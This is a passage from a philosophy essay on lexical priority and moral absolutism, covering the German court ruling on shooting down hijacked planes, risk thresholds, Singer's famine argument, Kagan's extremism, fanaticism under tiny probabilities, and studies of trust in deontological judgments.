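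Defenders of the Act argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could know that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that fighter jets can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. Cabin crew added that the situation on board can change within seconds. These doubts support the ruling, but it does not depend on them. The court found it inconceivable that a statute could allow the deliberate killing of innocent passengers, "especially" when the facts are uncertain.

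The court was even more dismissive of the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, which it called an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the suggestion that the passengers have become part of the weapon. The most serious objection was that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court accepted this duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means, just as a moral constraint normally limits the means by which someone may pursue a goal.

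The judges declined to decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state itself, and they limited the ruling to operations outside war. This leaves room for an exception like Walzer's supreme emergency. Within its scope, though, the rule has no threshold, however many people on the ground are in danger.

The court treated a plane carrying only attackers differently. It reasoned that they have chosen to attack and can save themselves at any moment by turning away, so holding them responsible respects them as people who make their own decisions. Killing them therefore doesn't violate their dignity. The court then weighed the severity of killing them against the lives at stake and the danger from falling debris, and found that shooting down the plane could be proportionate. The judgment therefore combines a strict rule against killing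 passengers with a graded test for killing hijackers. The court still struck down the entire provision because the federal government had no power to enact it.

German criminal courts are just as unwilling to weigh lives by number. Schulze Zurmussen (2026), in *Ferdinand von Schirach*, explains that they reject the defence of necessity when one life is set against another. They did so even in the "Cat King" case, in which a man had tried to kill a woman because others had convinced him that a demon would otherwise destroy millions. Some legal scholars object that two lives can be worth more than one even if all lives have equal value. But most of these scholars wouldn't allow the killing merely because it saves more people than it kills. They also require, for example, that the victims are beyond rescue anyway.

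### The audience as jury

The Constitutional Court expressly left open whether someone who shot down a hijacked plane despite the ruling would be guilty of a crime. Ferdinand von Schirach, a lawyer, wrote a play about that question. In "Terror", which opened in Berlin in October 2015, terrorists hijack a plane with 164 people on board and steer it towards a stadium holding 70,000. Lars Koch, a fighter pilot, shoots it down against orders. He knows about the 2006 judgment and that the passengers were trying to overpower the hijackers. He stands trial for 164 murders, and the audience votes on the verdict, with a different ending for each result.

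By November 2025, according to Schulze Zurmussen, 603,129 people had seen the play at 123 theatres in 32 countries. During the UK premiere run, the Lyric theatre in London reported 330,861 votes worldwide in *Guilty. Not Guilty. What's already been decided…*, with 201,705 (61%) for acquittal and 129,156 for conviction. Von Schirach said in an interview in The Theatre Times that the split is almost always about 60 to 40. He had expected people to prefer sacrificing the few, and was surprised that 40% accepted the prosecutor's complicated arguments. German public television also broadcast a version in which, according to the INPUT Archive, viewers voted online, by telephone or by text message.

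The huge number of votes doesn't make the results representative of public opinion. People who buy tickets for a courtroom drama are not a random sample of any country, and a worldwide total weights each country by its ticket sales. The voters had also just heard two long speeches, unlike most people who answer surveys.

It is also unclear what views the votes expressed. A person can believe that the state must never authorise such a killing and still acquit a pilot who had seconds to decide. In the play's version of the acquittal, the judge says that a court can't review a decision of conscience, which is not the same as endorsing the shooting. The audience can't find Koch guilty and then pardon him. Some may have voted to convict him because he disobeyed orders.

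Even a voter who convicted Koch purely for the killing need not be an absolutist. Koch saved about 427 people for each one he killed. A threshold deontologist who permits killing only when it saves at least a thousand people for each one killed would also convict him, because the stadium would have had to hold 164,000 people to meet that threshold.

Some 129,000 people heard the case for saving 70,000 lives and still voted to convict the man who saved them. Whatever their reasons, their votes at least show that this verdict is not a fringe one among theatregoers.

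The judges are hard to fit into any of Cassam's senses of extremism. They acted by issuing a written judgment. Their view is not at the pacifist end of the scale, because they would let the state kill hijackers and they left war aside. They also considered opposing arguments one at a time. They share only their refusal to count lives with the people usually called fanatics.

### Lexical priority and the problem of risk

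German law gives the dignity of the passengers what philosophers call lexical priority over the lives on the ground, which means that no number of those lives can outweigh it. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, where later letters matter only between words that start the same way.

Absolutism is the most familiar view of this kind, but Huemer (2010) points out many others in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, including consequentialist ones. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill thought intellectual pleasures were better than any quantity of merely sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Cardinal Newman thought a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

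All these views are clear when people know whether an act will break a rule, but people rarely know this for certain. A rule against killing the innocent doesn't by itself settle how to treat a 1% chance of killing an innocent person.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this into a serious objection with a case in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose that it is right to kill him if he is doing this on purpose, but absolutely wrong if he is doing it by accident, and you can't tell which. Huemer notes that some absolutists would shoot him even if he were doing it by accident, so the case is aimed at those who wouldn't.

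Huemer sets out three policies an absolutist might adopt. One forbids any act with any chance of breaking the rule. This policy would save nobody from the avalanche and would forbid almost everything else. It would forbid driving a friend to the airport, because the drive might kill a pedestrian. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, it would forbid any plan for the afternoon, because the plan might break a forgotten promise. The policy also has odd results when applied to Parfit's view. Nearly anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training, so all charitable money should go to art schools before any goes to people whose lives are barely worth living.

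The opposite policy forbids an act only when it is certain to break the rule. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The policy would permit shooting a skier who was 99% likely to be innocent if enough people were in the avalanche's path.

That leaves a risk threshold, where a large enough benefit can justify the act only if the probability of breaking the rule is below a certain level. Most people do roughly this, and so did the German court for planes that seem to carry only attackers. Nobody can be completely sure that there isn't a captive crew member on board, but the court required only "sufficiently reliable" knowledge that the plane is a weapon and no indication that uninvolved people are on it.

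### When two permitted acts add up to a forbidden one

Suppose that the threshold is 10%, and that two skiers on different slopes are each about to kill a different group of ten people. Each has an 8% chance of being innocent, and the chances are independent. Since 8% is below the threshold, you may shoot either skier, whatever you do about the other. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%, so the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4%. That is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both.

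This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is all right to do A whether or not you do B, and all right to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be all right to do both.

If we judge each shot separately and ignore the total risk, whether you may kill both skiers depends on how many bullets you use, which is hard to believe. The threshold would allow two separate shots, but if you were a good enough marksman to hit both skiers with one bullet, it would forbid that single act because the risk is 15.4%.

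The other reply is to count all your acts together, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of your allowed risk. This would make the criminal courts unworkable, even if it may seem tolerable for skiers. If the highest acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.01%, then by the 1,054th conviction the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person is above 10%. After a million convictions, they have probably punished about a hundred innocent people.

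Counting each person's risks separately doesn't help much. As Huemer points out, a juror who had previously helped convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence would then need stronger evidence than a fellow juror who had not.

Saying that the rule only forbids intending to kill the innocent doesn't help either. The rifleman certainly intends to kill the skier, but he doesn't know whether the skier is innocent.

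### Protecting each person separately

In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the risks should not be added together. If the rule exists because each person has a right not to be killed, what matters is the risk each person faces. Each skier faces a risk of 8%, so neither has a complaint, and nobody faces the combined risk of 15.4%. You may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts also do no wrong, because each defendant faces only a tiny risk of wrongful punishment, even though it is virtually certain that somebody will suffer it.

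This fits the German court's reasoning quite well, since dignity belongs to each passenger and can't be added up across the plane. But it works only for constraints that protect individuals, so it doesn't help absolutists who care mainly about not becoming murderers themselves. The authors were not defending absolutism for its own sake, and remarked that "hardly any (secular) contemporary deontologist is an absolutist".

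The problem also recurs when the same person faces several risks. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a different drug that might harm her. If each drug has an 8% chance of harming her and the limit is 10%, the doctor may give any one of them but not all three, because together they carry a 22% risk.

Huemer gives an example that is a bigger problem for a limit on the risk to each person. A soldier in a just war can end it in either of two ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. If the limit is 10% per person, he may not shoot the brother. But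 he may destroy a city, which is certain to kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

I think this defeats the proposal as a complete theory of risk. A defender could add a limit on the expected number of victims, but that would reintroduce the numbers that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch wanted to exclude.

### A threshold from stochastic dominance

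Another complaint about risk thresholds is that any particular figure seems arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive one from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $1 ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. But the $2 ticket gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing the dominated option.

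Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The probability that he promised is *q*. An absolutist about promises ranks keeping a promise as the best possible outcome and breaking one as the worst. The two outcomes in which he made no promise fall in between, and going to the game is the better of them.

| Result at least as good as | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
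|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without having promised | 1 | 1 − *q* |
| Enjoying the game innocently | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| Keeping a promise | *q* | 0 |

Painting is at least as good in every row if *q* is at least 1 − *q*, so he must paint if *q* is at least 50%. The threshold can be lower if he isn't sure that he would enjoy the game. In one of Tarsney's examples, it is 40%.

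This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but a 50% limit is far too generous for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge punish a defendant who was 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney admits this, and says that the argument only sets a minimum, to which deontologists may add stricter principles. He also admits that it is natural to want the limit to depend on both how bad the wrong would be and how likely it is, and that this pushes deontologists towards multiplying the two, as consequentialists do.

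In the skiers case, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. Someone who could shoot the skiers one at a time is making two choices, even if one bullet carries out both. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, there is only one choice, and its combined risk counts. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have used two. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive but accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

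### Which kinds of absolutism are consistent

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks more formally which kinds of absolutism can meet four reasonable conditions. A theory should give a verdict on every act, allow some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to break a rule, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Lee-Stronach proves that no theory can meet all four if it judges each act without comparing it to the alternatives. Such theories also fail when every option is bad. Suppose a theory forbids any act with more than a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. If the only options carry risks of 20% and 90%, the theory forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the 20% risk.

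Two kinds of absolutism that compare the options do pass. Under the lexicographic kind, people must minimize expected wrongdoing and consider other benefits only to break ties. It is consistent and always gives an answer. But Lee-Stronach concedes that it puts the slightest chance of avoiding a wrong above any amount of good, however certain. If each skier has a one-in-a-billion chance of being innocent, you have to let all twenty people die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical". One could ignore very small probabilities, but then the answer again depends on whether one adds them up first.

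The other kind caps the value of doing good. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never add more than 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives then justifies a killing that is certain to be wrong, but a big enough rescue can justify up to a 10% risk of wrongful killing. This looks like the best option for absolutists, because it allows ordinary life to go on and lets the acceptable risk depend on how serious the wrong is.

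The skiers are still a problem for it. Suppose saving ten people is worth 90 points and saving twenty is worth 99, because the total is close to the ceiling. Each shot has an 8% chance of losing 1,000 points, an expected loss of 80.

| Choice | Value of lives saved | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Shoot both | 99 | 160 | −61 |

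You should therefore save one group and let the other die, even though the groups are exactly alike. But if you treat the shots as separate decisions, each worth 90 points, you should take both shots. Lee-Stronach's thesis accepts that this type of solution needs a principled way to decide whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

Lee-Stronach also accepts that absolutists must explain why someone's rescue should be worth less because other people are rescued too. The proposed explanation is that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve it, so happiness produced by torturing a child has little or no moral value. This is plausible for torture but less so for the second group of skiing victims, whose lives seem to matter just as much as the first group's.

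### Does absolutism survive?

Huemer's own solution is to drop lexical priority. If a certain breach of the rule has some finite weight, then a chance *p* of breaching it has *p* times that weight. Suppose that killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least 100 people. An 8% risk of doing so is justified if it saves at least eight, so you may shoot one skier to save ten. Shooting two skiers must save at least sixteen people to be justified, and it saves twenty, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology, but it keeps a strong constraint against killing and avoids the paradox.

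Tarsney also gives what may be the best argument against absolutism, although the paper defends deontologists. The argument starts with someone who may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do it separately, and so may one person on a thousand occasions. That person may then take all thousand risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button that does the same as all of them. Next, the separate buttons are removed. The risks are then arranged so that exactly ten innocent people will die, instead of about ten, and finally the person learns who they are. Each step seems too small to matter, but at the end the person knowingly kills ten identified innocent people to save 10,000.

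An absolutist has to draw a line somewhere. Tarsney would draw it where there are no longer separate buttons to press, so that shooting two skiers with one bullet counts as a single choice. Another possibility is to draw it between running a risk and choosing a known victim. That would explain why a judge may convict people, knowing that some unidentified defendants will be innocent, while a pilot may not shoot down passengers he knows to be innocent.

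This distinction is hard to defend. Sven Ove Hansson, who writes on the ethics of risk, proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Criminal courts might pass this test. But before anyone knows who will be on which plane, a law that lets the air force shoot down hijacked planes might also make everyone safer, as long as the air force rarely shoots by mistake. The German court rejected the idea that passengers had agreed to such a bargain. Absolutists who defend criminal courts by appealing to everyone's advantage need a further reason not to defend the Aviation Security Act in the same way.

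Absolutism survives as a consistent position, because some of Lee-Stronach's versions contain no contradiction. But it loses much of its appeal, which was partly that it seemed to spare people from weighing lives. An absolutist who is willing to drive a car has to decide how much risk to an innocent person is acceptable and for what benefit. A threshold deontologist makes the same sort of judgment, and the absolutist's is no easier to justify. The absolutist still differs in refusing to go on weighing once the risk is high enough, but Huemer is right that it is hard to find evidence that favors this refusal over assigning a very heavy but finite weight.

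This problem affects the court's ban on shooting down passengers less than it affects most strict rules, because there is seldom much doubt that the passengers are innocent. It does arise when a plane appears to carry only hijackers. The government would then have to decide how sure it must be that nobody else is on board, and the judgment doesn't specify a probability.

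## Singer's argument on famine, and the consequentialist as extremist

In the philosophical debate about how much people owe to strangers, "extremist" is a name for consequentialists, who judge acts by weighing all their consequences. Some consequentialists accept the name. Their opponents, called "moderates", think a person may buy a new coat while other people starve.

The debate goes back to November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal (now Bangladesh) into refugees. *Famine, affluence, and morality* (Singer, 1972) argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by spending money on luxuries instead of sending it to the refugees. By Singer's figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, or about £52 each, and donors had given a total of about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million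 of this, and had already spent over £275 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* contains the full essay and a later postscript.

### Singer's premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
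3. By giving money to relief organisations, we can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.

It follows that we ought to give the money, and that keeping it is wrong, not merely ungenerous. The second premise is the controversial one, and the wording above is Singer's strong version of it. The weak version requires us only to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version but thinks that even by the weak one, the way most people in rich countries live is wrong.

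Singer argues that anyone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death. He then argues that two differences between the pond and the famine in Bengal don't matter. One is distance, because relief workers can help people ten thousand miles away almost as effectively as a donor could help someone next door. The other is that millions of other people could also help. If everyone gave £5, nobody would have to give more, but not everyone will. Other people standing around the pond doing nothing would not make a passer-by any less obliged to save the child.

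Singer's wording matters for the charge of extremism because he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice of moral importance. His principle therefore doesn't require anyone to kill or steal for famine relief, and a person who believes in strict constraints can accept it. It conflicts only with generous options, which are permissions to do less good than one could.

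To see what each version requires, suppose someone has $40,000 a year after tax, spends $6,000 of it on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, and could live and keep working on $12,000. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 it received.

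| Policy | Gives each year | Keeps | Deaths prevented each year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pledge | $4,000 | $36,000 | 1.1 | 43 |
| Singer's weak version | $6,000 | $34,000 | 1.6 | 65 |
| Singer's strong version | $28,000 | $12,000 | 7.5 | 302 |

The first row is the pledge promoted by Giving What We Can, an organisation that Singer's essay inspired, and 11,189 people have taken it. In this example, even they give less than the weak version requires. The last row may still be too lenient, because the strong version requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieves. Singer says this would leave them living very nearly like a Bengali refugee. He also accepts that, as things are, we ought to work full time to relieve suffering of this kind, though not so hard that we wear ourselves out and become less effective.

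The weak version can demand more than it appears to, because it leaves open whether to judge each gift separately or all of them together. Someone with this income hardly ever sacrifices anything morally significant by giving away $40, but a thousand such gifts would take the whole income. This is like the problem of the two skiers, where two acceptable risks added up to an unacceptable one. The philosopher John Arthur also pointed out that people could regard fashionable clothes as morally significant, and Singer conceded in the postscript that this makes the weak version's duty too easy to avoid.

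Singer expected readers to think his conclusion must be mistaken because it was so far from what everyone believes. He replied that it would have seemed less extraordinary in other times and places, and quoted the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor. Others worried that people who are told morality requires so much will abandon it altogether, including its prohibition on murder. Singer thought this unlikely, and said the worry bears only on what we should demand of others, not on what we ought to do ourselves.

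### Kagan's extremist and moderate

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, went further. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) says the claim that we all constantly fail to meet morality's demands strikes us as "outrageously extreme", and adds, "But it is true." *Précis of The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1991) describes the book as an attack on the commonsense beliefs that there are limits to the sacrifices morality requires and that some acts are forbidden even if they would do more good overall.

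In Kagan's terminology, the extremist rejects both beliefs, holding that morality contains neither options nor constraints and that everyone must always do whatever has the best results. The moderate defends ordinary morality and accepts both. Other writers use "extremist" differently. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, defines "Extremism about Demands" as the view that morality is much more demanding than common sense allows, and lists both Singer and Kagan as advocates. Someone who believes in strict constraints but no options would be an extremist in Berkey's sense but not in Kagan's.

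In Cassam's scheme this is ideological extremism, since the view is at one end of a scale of how much morality requires, with egoism at the other. It is also far from what most people think. Only half of the view leads to extreme methods. Giving away most of one's income harms nobody else, but someone who rejects all constraints would also kill one person to save two. Neither half involves hating outsiders or being indifferent to suffering, and if anything, the extremist cares about more people's suffering than the moderate does.

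Kagan's main argument is that moderates can't explain their own position. His paper *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* sets out three requirements for a defence of options. It must show why a person may sometimes refuse to do the most good. It must not excuse us from saving a life when doing so involves no sacrifice, because nearly everyone agrees that we are required to save it. And it must leave people free to sacrifice their own interests for the greater good, since the moderate regards this as admirable.

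Kagan shows how hard it is to explain together why people may pursue their own ends, why they may help others instead, and why they must sometimes help. David Heyd suggested that we can't compare the strength of our reasons to pursue our own ends with that of our reasons to help others. This explains why a person may choose either, but not why anyone ever has to help, even at a trivial sacrifice. Thomas Nagel held that our reasons to pursue our own projects often outweigh our reasons to help. This explains why a pianist may practise instead of raising money for famine relief, but it makes it hard to see why the pianist may raise the money, since that would go against the stronger reasons.

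The obvious defence of options is that helping can demand too great a sacrifice. Eriksson (1991), a Swedish review of Kagan's book, illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose I may let a stranger die if saving him would cost me a million kronor. Then why may I not murder a stranger to get his million? In both cases, doing the right thing would leave me a million kronor worse off. A moderate can reply that the stranger has a right not to be killed but no similar right to be rescued at any price. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the moderate's permission to keep the money depend on a constraint against killing, which needs its own defence.

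Moderates have tried to meet the challenge in various ways. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, treats helping the poor as an imperfect duty, which traditionally leaves people some freedom to decide when and how much to help. But Kagan can ask what justifies that freedom too.

### The demandingness objection

Many philosophers reject this reasoning by raising the demandingness objection. They say that if a theory requires an ordinary person to give up 70% of their income, the theory must be wrong, whether or not anyone can explain why.

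David Sobel gives the best reply to the objection that consequentialism demands too much, using an example that *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* (Tedesco, 2011) discusses at length. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die without one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, which seems to demand a lot of him. But a theory that lets Joe keep both kidneys lets Sally die, so it demands even more of her. The objection works only if the losses a theory requires people to bear count for more than the losses it allows them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove.

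Tedesco points out that the consequentialist's reply has a similar problem. Kagan won't accept a moral distinction unless we can give a reason for it, and calls unsupported ones "dangling distinctions". Brad Hooker, who defends a milder kind of consequentialism, thinks some moral convictions are credible before anyone gives a reason for them. Both agree that explanations have to stop somewhere. A moderate can therefore say that they may stop at the difference between taking Joe's kidney and failing to give Sally one. The moderate can add that Kagan also assumes, without deriving it from anything deeper, that everyone always has a reason to promote the good.

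Tedesco tries to break the tie with neuroscience. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and others suggest that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge partly because the thought triggers an emotional response. Tedesco concludes that moral intuitions may be little more than evolutionary residue, so we should not trust them without further support. But this casts at least as much doubt on Singer's pond example. The sight of a drowning child also provokes strong emotions, and evolution would explain why we care more about a child in front of us than about one in Bengal. If we discount emotional reactions, we lose the example that makes Singer's principle so persuasive.

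Neither side has refuted the other. Kagan has shown that ordinary morality has no tidy rationale, which is embarrassing for moderates, but many true beliefs lack one. Sobel's point does weaken the objection that Singer's view is too extreme. Someone who objects because of what the donor must give up has to explain why the child's loss doesn't make the alternative more extreme.

### Better and worse instead of right and wrong

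Alastair Norcross defends a form of consequentialism that makes no demands. On this scalar view, set out in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), acts are better or worse than their alternatives, and consequentialists have no fundamental need to call any of them right or wrong. Giving $28,000 is better than giving $6,000, which is better than giving nothing. Because the view doesn't require a person to give any particular amount, nobody can object that it requires too much.

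Norcross argues that any line between right and wrong amounts of giving would be arbitrary. Suppose that everyone is obliged to give 10% of their income. Smith is hesitating between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. If you could persuade only one of them to give the extra 1%, and it would do the same amount of good either way, a consequentialist would have no reason to choose Smith over Jones, even though only Smith would cross the line from wrong to right. Norcross concludes that the line isn't important.

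Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds the example confusing. If Jones does more good by giving 12% than by giving 10%, a consequentialist who thinks we must do the most good would not say that Jones is obliged to give only 10%. Kagan repairs the example by supposing that Smith would do the most good by giving 10% and Jones by giving 15%. He agrees that you have no more reason to persuade Smith than Jones. But he says the line between right and wrong should still matter to Smith, because a person who acts wrongly has made a mistake, and people look to morality to learn how to avoid mistakes. Smith can learn from a ranking that giving 10% is better than giving 9%, but not whether giving 9% is acceptable.

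Kagan also argues that a theory can both rank acts and divide them into right and wrong. A traditional consequentialist can say that when one should give $1,000, giving $500 and giving $100 are both wrong, and giving $100 is worse. He accuses Norcross of inconsistency for saying that consequentialists should do without the notion of rightness while also proposing an account on which an act counts as right or wrong by comparison with whatever alternative the conversation makes relevant.

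It is also doubtful that the scalar view is less demanding. Case (2016) argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that how demanding a moral theory is depends on what it gives us most reason to do, not on whether it uses the word "required". A burdensome law that nobody enforces or takes seriously isn't demanding in any sense worth worrying about. Norcross has to say that the badness of murder gives us as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would, or his theory would treat murder too leniently. But then the badness of letting people starve gives us equally strong reasons to donate.

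The $40,000 earner shows how strong those reasons are. If they keep the $28,000, about 7.5 more children die each year than if they give it away. A murder adds one death, plus the fear and grief it causes. If deaths matter most, then on the scalar view keeping the money is several times worse than a murder, when each is compared with its alternative. Norcross can decline to call this person a wrongdoer, but a moderate will find that ranking just as extreme as Kagan's verdict.

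### Fanaticism and tiny probabilities

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something else that can follow from weighing everything. The usual way to weigh uncertain results is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected value. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ people. If every life counts equally, the expected values are:

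- Certain rescue: 1 × 1,000 = 10³ lives
- Gamble: 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives

The gamble is therefore better by a factor of ten million, and it would still be better at any probability of winning above one in 10²⁷. Yet someone who had taken it once a second since the Big Bang would have let 1,000 people die each time and would almost certainly never have won.

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability, however tiny, and any modest benefit, there is some prize so large that having that chance of winning it is better than getting the benefit for certain. In the example, this implies that some number of lives is a large enough prize, but not necessarily that 10³⁰ is. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive but defends it with arguments that don't assume expected value theory.

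The simplest argument proceeds by small steps. Saving 1,000 people for certain seems worse than a 99.9999% chance of saving vastly more people. That in turn seems worse than a chance of saving vastly more again, with a probability 0.0001% lower than before, and so on. After about 46 million such steps, the probability is below one in 10²⁰. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the certain rescue. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step no increase in the number of people saved could make up for reducing the probability by a millionth.

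Another argument concerns scale. Suppose you would give up saving one person for a one in 10²⁰ chance of a large enough prize, but would never give up saving 1,000 people for the same chance of any prize. Then multiplying both the lives saved and the prize by 1,000 changes your verdict, although the choice has the same structure. You could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit for such a chance. But Wilkinson shows that there must then be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

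Wilkinson's last two arguments are stranger, and rely on our uncertainty about the past. If what matters is the total value of everything that ever happens, the lives of the ancient Egyptians count too. We can't change those lives, but we are unsure how good they were. Wilkinson proves that if we are unsure in a particular way, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain rescue once we add the Egyptians' welfare to both options. The gamble then gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. People who reject fanaticism may therefore have to prefer the gamble when they are unsure about ancient Egypt, and not prefer it when they know the facts.

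The result is even odder if the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation and years of archaeology could remove it. You know in advance that, whatever you discover, you will conclude that the gamble is no better than the certain rescue. But until you do the research, you must prefer the gamble.

These results are awkward, but they depend on great uncertainty. For the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses as an example, the spread has to be at least the certain benefit divided by the probability of winning. Here that is 1,000 ÷ 10⁻²⁰, or 10²³ lives. Nobody is that unsure about ancient Egypt, though someone might be about life in distant galaxies. Wilkinson would reply that events we can't affect should make no difference, however many lives they involve.

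### Alternatives to fanaticism

One alternative is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, as the French naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently. Absolutists use the same kind of threshold to decide when a risk of breaking a rule is acceptable, and the cutoff is just as hard to set here. Another alternative is to put a ceiling on the value of saving lives, like the one that allows some absolutists to take risks. If saving any number of people is worth at most a million times as much as saving 1,000, then a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving more people is never worth taking over saving 1,000 for certain. The ceiling has the same drawback as it does for absolutists, which is that the value of saving someone depends on how many other people are doing well, perhaps including people who lived in ancient Egypt.

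Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that neither proposal deals with the cases that matter most in practice. A voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction may likewise change the odds only slightly. Such cases involve a tiny difference between two large probabilities, so there are no tiny probabilities to ignore. Tarsney proves that a general rule against giving up sure benefits for tiny differences in probability conflicts with three very plausible principles: a ban on circular preferences, a weak dominance principle, and the claim that any outcome could be better or worse.

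Tarsney recommends the middle position that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A person may have no settled preference between the 1,000 lives and the gamble. This is probably the most comfortable position for someone who finds both Wilkinson's conclusion and the alternatives unbelievable, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose.

Absolutists who would let the avalanches happen rather than accept a one-in-a-billion risk of shooting an innocent skier are fanatical in much the same way, because they also put no limit on how much one outcome can matter.

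### Whom people trust

Outside philosophy, people seem more suspicious of those who would sacrifice one person for several than of those who refuse. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested this in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. American volunteers recruited online read about two people who had considered the footbridge case. One would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one. The other refused because killing is "just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

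In the first study, 195 volunteers rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy. The average ratings differed by 1.1 standard deviations for morality and 1.07 for trustworthiness, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. In later studies the volunteers also played a trust game, in which they could send some money to one of these people. The experimenter would multiply it, and the recipient would decide how much to return.

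| Dilemma | Volunteers | Share sent to the one who refused | Share sent to the one who accepted | Effect size | Preferred the one who refused as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 | 74% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 | 65% |

In the trapdoor case, a switch drops the man onto the track, so nobody has to push him. The gap was smaller but remained, which suggests people are not reacting only to the physical violence. In another study with 292 volunteers, people thought better of someone who accepted the sacrifice but found the decision very difficult, although they did not send that person significantly more money.

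In a conversation with Crockett, published as *Deontology Or Trustworthiness?* (Crockett and Kahneman 2016), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman offers the explanation that someone who takes a consequentialist position is telling you they might break the rules when dealing with you. That is a sensible worry about a business partner, but it would also apply to a threshold deontologist whose threshold was low enough. The experiments compared only two answers to the dilemma, so they don't show whether people trust absolutists more than people with very high thresholds.

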